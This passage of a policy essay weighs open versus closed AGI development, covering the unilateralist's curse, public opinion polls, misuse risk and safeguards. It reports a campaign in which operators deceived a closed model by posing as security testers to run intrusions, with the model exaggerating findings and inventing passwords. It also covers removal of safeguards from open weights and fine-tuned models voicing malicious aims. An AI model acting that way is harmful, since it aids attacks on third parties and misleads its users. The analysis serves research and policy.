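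The second and fourth elements are also in tension. The host government must be able to shut the company down if it becomes dangerous, but must not be able to take it over. A government that can close a company might get much of what it wants by threatening to do so. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. The data centres would stop if enough of these governments withheld their signals, but no country could stop them alone. This would protect foreign shareholders, but the US government would have to accept that a group of other states could switch off its leading AI company.

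Bostrom concedes several other weaknesses. People in poor countries would have very little influence, although governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. Rival states would probably keep their own AGI projects. And if AI improved very fast, regulators could not write rules quickly enough, so more would depend on the character and competence of the people in key positions. He suggests putting government representatives inside the company or setting up a standing oversight board in that case, though the arrangement would then begin to resemble a national project with foreign shareholders.

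Supporters of transparency would find little to satisfy them in Bostrom's suggestions. A stock-market listing normally brings disclosure duties and whistleblower protections, but Bostrom lists these among the reasons AI companies prefer to stay private. One of his suggestions for companies that find American rules too burdensome is to list in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where they would have to disclose less.

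He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, but he still presents his 2017 worry about close races as the main reason to prefer a single company.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom had already worked on a more general argument against leaving such decisions to many separate developers. Suppose several developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. All want what is best for the world, and each tests the model and decides independently whether to release it. If just one wrongly decides that the model is safe, it gets released, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem.

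If each of n developers independently misjudges the release as safe with probability p, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance (p = 0.05) of mistakenly making a harmful release, the chance of at least one such release is about 14 per cent with three developers and about 40 per cent with ten.

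In the original model, p, the chance that any one person acts, depends on how harmful the action is. Each person estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, which is a fairly clear harm, one person goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50 per cent. This can happen without anybody being selfish, or even biased towards acting.

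The argument counts against closed competitors as well as open ones, because any one of ten companies could start a training run that the other nine consider reckless. It is strongest against open weights because nobody can recall them once they are released.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Supporters of transparency make much the same argument about AGI. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

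Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their evidence first, and each could require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their own estimate of the benefit is at least about half a standard deviation above zero, and each of four only if it is at least a full standard deviation above. None of this requires a central authority, but developers in a race are unlikely to raise their standards voluntarily, so institutionalists want a body that can hold them to a joint decision. If three developers had to vote and a release needed a majority, the chance of a harmful one would fall from 14 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

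These figures assume independent errors, but real developers use similar tests, read the same research and hire from one another. If ten developers always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 5 per cent, the same as for one. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 23 per cent. Correlation therefore makes the curse milder, but it also weakens the remedy, because developers who make the same mistake will vote the same wrong way, and a regulator that relies on the same tests will probably agree with them.

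A veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken body can block a beneficial release. If ten bodies must all approve such a release, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Majority voting makes both kinds of mistake rarer, so long as the errors are not shared. Someone who thinks that a bad release of AGI could be catastrophic might still prefer the veto and accept the loss of many useful releases.

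A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Whistleblowers, for example, usually act alone, and people often have reason to be grateful to them. Their argument against acting alone is more convincing when applied to releasing a dangerous model's weights than to telling the public that the model exists, because a mistaken disclosure does much less damage.

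### Delegation and consent

A body that rarely makes mistakes may still lack legitimacy, the right to decide for other people. Institutionalists usually trace that right to delegation. Voters choose legislators, who set up an agency, which hires experts. Few patients could assess a drug trial themselves, but they can accept a regulator's decision because the regulator knows more than they do, courts can review its work, and legislators can take away its powers.

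Supporters of open development put more weight on the consent of the people affected and on their right to know. AGI could change, perhaps irreversibly, the lives of people who had no vote for the legislature that regulates it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that "humanity as a whole" should make a decision with such consequences, rather than leaving it to a race between companies and nations. However, he concludes that governments should cap the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody builds AGI for now, not that developers should work in the open. No existing body could make the decision for humanity, either. The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote regardless of population, and many of those states don't let their people choose the government.

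Suppose excellent researchers who want everyone to share the benefits of AGI work on it in secret and succeed. Someone who judges authority only by its results would have no objection, but someone who cares about consent would say the researchers still wronged people by exposing everyone to a serious risk without telling them or giving them a chance to refuse it or ask for something different.

Delegation does not clearly justify a secret project either, because legislators cannot withdraw a power they don't know anyone is using. Harry Truman was vice-president but did not learn of the Manhattan Project until after Franklin Roosevelt died. An institutionalist might accept a secret project if a legislative committee knew about it and could stop it, which is how oversight of intelligence agencies is supposed to work. Supporters of open transparency would object that the committee would depend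 on the project for most of its information.

The researchers could reply that an announcement would make rivals race harder, and that they will answer for their actions afterwards. Kokotajlo doubts that secrecy would slow those rivals. A promise to answer later is worth less for AGI than for most projects, because whoever controls the system might by then be too powerful to hold to account. The example also assumes that the project is benevolent, but outsiders cannot distinguish a benevolent secret project from a self-serving one, and people in a self-serving project may sincerely think that it is benevolent.

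Even if this argument rules out secrecy, it does not justify open weights. People need to know that a project exists, what it is for, how dangerous it may be and who can stop it before they can consent or object, but they do not need the weights. A developer that publishes weights also makes an irreversible decision for everyone. The people who might suffer from misuse have no more say in that decision than they would in a secret project, though they can find out about it.

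### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence makes public consent a condition for building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose executive director is Aguirre, published the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

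AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the first condition, scientific agreement on safety, but not the second, strong public support. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would remain if most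 people still did not want it, perhaps because they feared for their work or their influence over how they live. The statement sets no threshold for "strong" support and does not specify which countries' people would count.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Three US surveys give some idea of what the public wants. Sargent and colleagues at the research organisation RAND questioned 2,000 adults from its standing panel in March and April 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the poll behind the Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online for it from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels, surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

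| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | How important is it that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems? (ten-point scale) | 78% gave 6 or more; 48% gave 10 |
| Sargent and colleagues | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first, then multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Future of Life Institute | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% chose never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable; 16% chose normal business processes or as fast as possible |
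| Future of Life Institute | Who should determine whether and how to develop it? | Scientific bodies and national regulators took the top three places; technology companies came fourth |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe? | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | That ban, or no regulation? | 63% to 17% |
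| AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show control? (agree or disagree) | 82% to 8% |

In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a temporary ban depends heavily on the alternative. The same ban gets 21 per cent against mandatory standards and 63 per cent against no regulation, so supporters and opponents of a ban could both quote the poll accurately. These forced choices are better evidence of support for a ban than the 82 per cent who favour not building something until it is safe, because that question offered no other option and people readily agree with a condition that sounds sensible. When respondents had to choose between regulated development and prohibition, they favoured regulated development.

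The Future of Life Institute's poll has a similar problem. Respondents could support several approaches, and the three most popular overall are hard to combine: heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular, but 52 per cent also supported unrestricted development.

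Before asking about superhuman AI, pollsters told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The institute reports that people who know more about AI want stricter rules. But one correct answer on its knowledge quiz was that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard the warnings were likely to score higher.

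Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from a separate question, on which 5 per cent supported the present course of unregulated development. When asked about superhuman AI, 16 per cent of the same sample wanted it to go ahead through normal business or as quickly as possible. A clear majority of 64 per cent still wanted it developed never or only after confirmation that it is safe, including 30 per cent who chose never. For expert-level AI, which is close to AGI, the combined figure was 56 per cent.

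The results are less clear on who should be in charge. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could just as well mean that people distrust every option. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one person in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Sargent and colleagues also asked who should run the systems, while the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide about developing them. Someone might reasonably want a government agency to regulate AGI but not to operate it. People who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while people more worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

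A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), which no campaign group or company commissioned, found that people see both risks and benefits in AI. Views of AI did not split along party lines, but Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Under any arrangement that relies on scientific consensus, one party's voters may therefore be less willing to accept what the scientists conclude.

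Public support for oversight has not produced the rules Americans say they want. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued after the midterm elections of November 2026 that policy was clearly out of step with voters. He cited figures that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. By his estimate, AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the governing party, and the president could still veto a bill the new Congress passed.

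These surveys are better evidence of whether Americans want oversight than of whether they would accept open weights, because their main questions are about regulation, speed and trust. They also cover only the United States, so even unanimous support would leave out the 95.8 per cent of humanity that Bostrom says a US national project would exclude.

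## Misuse: does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights has to judge whether attackers or defenders would gain more from them. The open-transparency argument depends on defenders gaining more. Its exact premise is that people will do less total harm with AI if everyone can have a capable model's weights than if the developer keeps them and sells access. This premise is about misuse, where somebody intends the harm, so it doesn't cover failures of control such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

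Testing the premise that wide access helps defenders more than attackers means comparing a future with wide access to one with restricted access. A criminal's use of an open-weight model is evidence against the premise only if he couldn't have done the same with a closed one, and a security team's use of an open-weight model supports it only if the team couldn't have bought equally good help.

The answer may also differ between fields. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can usually write a fix within weeks and install it on most users' machines over the internet. Hospitals and factories with old equipment take longer, but the fix exists and costs almost nothing to copy. Defence against a new biological virus is much slower. Amodei's best case in Anthropic's July post was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid vaccines. The first vaccines arrived within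 a year, but making and distributing enough of them took much longer.

### When publication helps defenders

Computer-security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find, and most now publish them after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix. This practice shaped an early dispute about AI in 2019, when OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2, its text generator, in stages because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, published his own team's model in full and argued that researchers need such tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same.

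Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Publishing a model's weights adds to this group people who could not have paid to train the model.

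Defenders, too, gain little from knowledge they already have or can't use. But their gain also depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to spread.

These factors all favor disclosing software flaws, but they favor disclosure less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps people make a bomb but doesn't help them build a better bunker.

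They thought AI was often more like the locks. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software update can't change. Software that detects fake voices would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls, which would mean surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

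The main objection, which the Brown students made, is that attackers will get the technology regardless. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that a state may be able to build its own system, but many other attackers cannot. They also want researchers to disregard that someone else is about to publish and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is sensible for a field that can agree on a rule, but less useful to a single developer whose competitors have already released something just as good.

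Their verdict has two limits when applied to today's models. They left out the economic and scientific benefits of publication, so a release could fail their test and still be worth making. They were also thinking mainly of fake text and voices, while much of the present worry is about AI that finds flaws in software, for which fixes exist and spread.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might be so destructive and so easy to use that their spread would be intolerable, even if wide access to technology were beneficial on average. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes this possibility by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

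The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things on their territory.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
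- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world output for over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Scientists elsewhere would have made the discovery anyway. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

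Bostrom argues that general protection against such discoveries would require real-time surveillance of everyone. Narrower measures could protect against particular dangers. For example, governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

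The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* reads Bostrom's paper as a case for a more powerful state. The main objection to that case is that whoever ran a worldwide surveillance system could use it to make their own rule permanent, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think this is less likely than a black ball. Bostrom does not claim that his argument settles whether such a system would be desirable. People who fear concentration of power more than terrorism can accept the hypothesis and still oppose the surveillance system.

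"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" supports closed models less than it first appears to. In its thought experiment about nuclear bombs that are easy to make, secrecy fails. If an AI model had an ability that would by default destroy civilization, a company that kept the model's weights private would only delay the release of a similar model by someone else. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to build protections.

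### Marginal risk

Few people think that any model released so far is a black ball. For ordinary dangers, the most widely used method is the one that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted from computer security. It assesses a release's marginal risk in six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, with these results as of February 2024:

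| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, from individuals to state groups, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
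| 3. Describe the defences without open models | Defenders run the same tools, add layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software is too widespread to withdraw |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None found of attackers succeeding with open models | Several real cases; open models made the images easier to produce |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against it | Fairly easily, since defenders can use AI too and know their own systems | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
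| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Abuse of models already released will continue |

They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger to society, though this did not make the studies wrong. They suggested that researchers disagreed about open models partly because they were answering different parts of the question.

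Their verdict on software is now out of date, because models have become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The assumption in the last row is also hard to reconcile with the case for release. It requires defenders to have better tools than attackers, but once a developer publishes its best model, both have the same one. Defenders then have to rely on other advantages, such as access to their own source code.

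Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks, that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and that they left out scenarios in which AI takes over. Comparing each release with what is already available creates a further problem. If ten releases in a row each increase attackers' success by 10 per cent, every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, yet together the releases have multiplied attackers' success by 2.6. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call this standard a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Shevlane and Dafoe avoid the problem by telling researchers to ignore how little one publication adds to the existing literature, but this means holding each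 developer responsible for what the whole field does.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The paper adds that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model. It recommends the most intensive testing for releases that are more capable than the best closed models.

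### A break-even calculation

A simple illustration shows how much extra defence the open-transparency premise requires. Suppose that without a release attackers succeed N times a year and each success does harm h on average, so that the yearly total is N × h. The release multiplies the number of successful attacks by u, and better defence cuts the harm from each by a share d. The total becomes

u × N × (1 − d) × h.

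This is lower than before only if u × (1 − d) is less than 1, which means that

d > 1 − 1/u.

If release makes successful attacks 1.4 times as common, total harm falls only if better defence cuts the harm from each attack by more than about 29 per cent. If release makes them three times as common, the cut has to be more than about 67 per cent.

Both numbers have to be marginal. The share d includes only the improvement that defenders could not have had without the release, so a security team that already uses an equally strong closed model may gain almost nothing. If attackers can already download an equally good model, u is close to 1 and the release needs to add very little new defence to be justified. Many people arguing about open weights overstate one number because they forget its baseline.

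The formula assumes that attackers and defenders benefit at the same time. Suppose instead that attackers benefit immediately, the defence arrives later, and we add up the harm over two years. If the defence takes a month, it has to be only slightly stronger than before, with thresholds of 30 per cent for u = 1.4 and 70 per cent for u = 3. If it takes a year, the threshold for u = 1.4 rises to 57 per cent. For u = 3, no defence is then enough, because even stopping every attack in the second year would not offset the extra harm in the first. This effect of delay is the reason for treating biology differently from software.

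An average also obscures differences in severity. A release that prevented thousands of minor frauds but made one engineered pandemic slightly more likely could reduce the number of attacks while greatly increasing expected deaths. For the worst dangers, the harm h is so large and so uncertain that people who agree about u and d may still disagree about the release.

### A laboratory trial with novices

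Researchers rarely measure u directly, because it would be unethical to run an experiment that gave models to terrorists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent in biology, a randomised trial of 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used to carry genes. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

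The main measure was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) did so, which is no meaningful difference. On cell culture alone, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, more people in the AI group got through.

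So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. The team had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete them. With the success rates it observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, the team therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. From this, it estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 (success is less likely with AI) to 2.62.

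The 1.4 in the break-even calculation comes from this estimate, but it is only a rough guide. Defence would have to cut harm by 62 per cent if u were at the top of the range, while release would need no extra defence if u were at the bottom. The ratio also measures only success at a laboratory task. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do. Help might add up over many steps, but the same model gave a ratio of 1.3 for finishing all three central tasks, which does not suggest that it does.

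The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice could not recognise the errors. People who used AI more did not do better, and over the eight weeks the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping.

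Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. Models and the tools that combine them with laboratory software have since improved, and people are getting better at using both. The strongest model in the trial, GPT-5, scored 150 on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, scored about 152. The trial therefore provides some evidence about the open-weight models of early 2026, but little about AGI, which by definition would match experts at the parts of the work that these models got wrong.

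The result gives institutionalists a reason not to treat high scores on biology tests as proof of danger, though it puts only weak limits on u. It doesn't support the premise that access favours defenders, because the trial didn't test defence and so provides no estimate of d.

### An espionage campaign through a closed model

The best-documented case of serious misuse involves Claude, a model whose weights Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic attributed the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

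The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the remaining work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators deceived the model by posing as security firms testing their clients' defences. Most of their software was standard open-source tools, so they had to build little beyond the connections between these tools and the model.

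Keeping the weights private did not prevent the misuse, and several victims had lost data before anyone intervened. But the attacks ran on a service that Anthropic could monitor, and it eventually detected them because they persisted. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts as it found them, alerted victims, worked with the authorities and used Claude to analyse the evidence. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have seen the attacks or had accounts to ban.

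We can't infer from one caught campaign how many others Anthropic missed. The company also wrote the only full account of the case, and it benefits commercially if readers conclude that developer monitoring works. It reports that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. These details are easier to believe because they are less flattering to the company's product.

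A ban also hinders a state-backed group less than an amateur, because the group can afford the computers to run an open-weight model and can switch to one as soon as a good enough model appears. Amateurs mostly rely on hosted services, so losing the account may end the attack. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, monitoring matters most for people in the Goldilocks zone, and a downloadable model also makes the biggest difference to them.

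### Safeguards that survive release

Much of this dispute persists because developers mostly can't yet build lasting safeguards into the weights themselves. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

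The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It found the model harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards even if it resists those prompts. The model also answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models from which people have stripped the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

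One response is to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or to design it to resist tampering. Critics have found such methods either too easy to circumvent or too damaging to the model's useful abilities, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, who think it is too early to give up on these methods.

Filtering the training data looks more promising, because the model never learns the information that someone might try to recover. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. However, they could still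 use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

Filtering also depends on sorting an enormous amount of text correctly. Modular training is meant to tolerate sorting errors better. The developer confines a type of knowledge to one part of the network during training, then removes that part before release. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), removing biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The method worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabeled, and restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after a standard unlearning method. In July 2026 Amodei singled out newer work on modular training by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. His view carries some weight because his company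 sells closed models that compete with open ones, but he wanted pre-release testing to determine whether such methods are enough.

Both methods suit biology better than software. A coding assistant does not need to know how to culture a virus, but it does need to spot flaws in code, and finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. It is also unclear whether either method would work for AGI, because a system that can do most intellectual work could read what its developers left out, or perhaps work it out from the science that remained.

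### What a few months are worth

Since safeguards mostly don't last, a developer's main protection against misuse of a dangerous model is to withhold the weights. This protection lasts until someone else releases the weights of an equally capable model. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open-weight models had lagged the best models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months. The gap on its index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

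AISI compared the models only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 performed most like a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting whether they could successfully attack a well-protected company.

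The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker or a defender could run it about seventy times for the price of one Claude Opus run.

The real lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a large jump in hacking ability, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match it. Kimi K3 still performed significantly below the newest closed models in a joint test by the two governments' institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

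Supporters of open release can argue that a delay of four to eight months has little value, because a patient attacker can wait that long while researchers, small companies and poorer countries go without the model. Institutionalists reply that defenders need those months. AISI also treats the lag as time for people with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before attackers have similar ones. The lag applies to each new capability, so defenders get a head start every time, as long as the closed developers stay ahead.

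For software, the institutionalist reply is strong if defenders use their head start. They need access to the closed model, and then they have to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them installed. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which found flaws in Firefox, is an example of the first two steps. But a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may not be on any company's list of approved customers. That volunteer would get a comparable model only when it becomes free to download, on the same day as attackers. If closed developers keep their lists short, much of the head start will be wasted.

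In biology, a few months is not enough for either side, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer. An institutionalist who fears engineered pandemics therefore has to prevent dangerous models from being released anywhere in the world for years, not just delay a release at home. Someone who thinks that impossible has a reason to use the months to build defences that work regardless of who has the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker no matter which model helped plan the attack.

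## Loss of control, and the pace of development

Screening DNA orders can stop a person who is planning an attack, but it does little about loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. Supporters of open transparency think the remedy is to have more people examine AI systems, because a small team may miss a fault or have reasons to overlook it. Institutionalists would rather limit how many developers build the systems, because any of them might make a fatal mistake.

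### Studying a model from the inside

Researchers can learn a lot about a model's behaviour by asking it questions, but they usually need the weights to find out why it behaves that way. With the weights, they can record the model's internal activity as it produces an answer, alter that activity, and see what changes.

Research on "emergent misalignment" in 2025 shows the difference between hosted access and open weights. Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-4o, a closed model, on code with hidden security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans when asked unrelated questions. The hosted service let them discover this effect, but not examine the model's internal activity to explain it. A few months later, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect in an open-weight Qwen model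 from Alibaba. Their paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour. Removing the pattern eliminated most of the behaviour, even in copies fine-tuned on different data.

OpenAI's researchers found something similar inside GPT-4o at about the same time, using weights that only the company had. So researchers needed access to the weights to find the explanation, but the weights didn't have to be public. Public weights let people with no tie to the developer do the work and let others repeat it. However, the Qwen model had only 14 billion parameters, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in much larger systems.

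### Goertzel's claim about values

Goertzel, the founder of OpenCog, makes the stronger claim that decentralised development would give an AGI better values in the first place. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a network on which independent developers' AI programs can trade services. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he argues that advanced ethical reasoning requires both the right design and the right situations during the system's growth. He wants the growing system to pursue broadly beneficial goals instead of goals that mainly benefit particular parties. A company or an army would tend to give it these narrower goals, so he would rather many independent people raised it.

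Betley's experiment gives some support to the first half of this. Training on one narrow, harmful task changed how the model behaved everywhere else.

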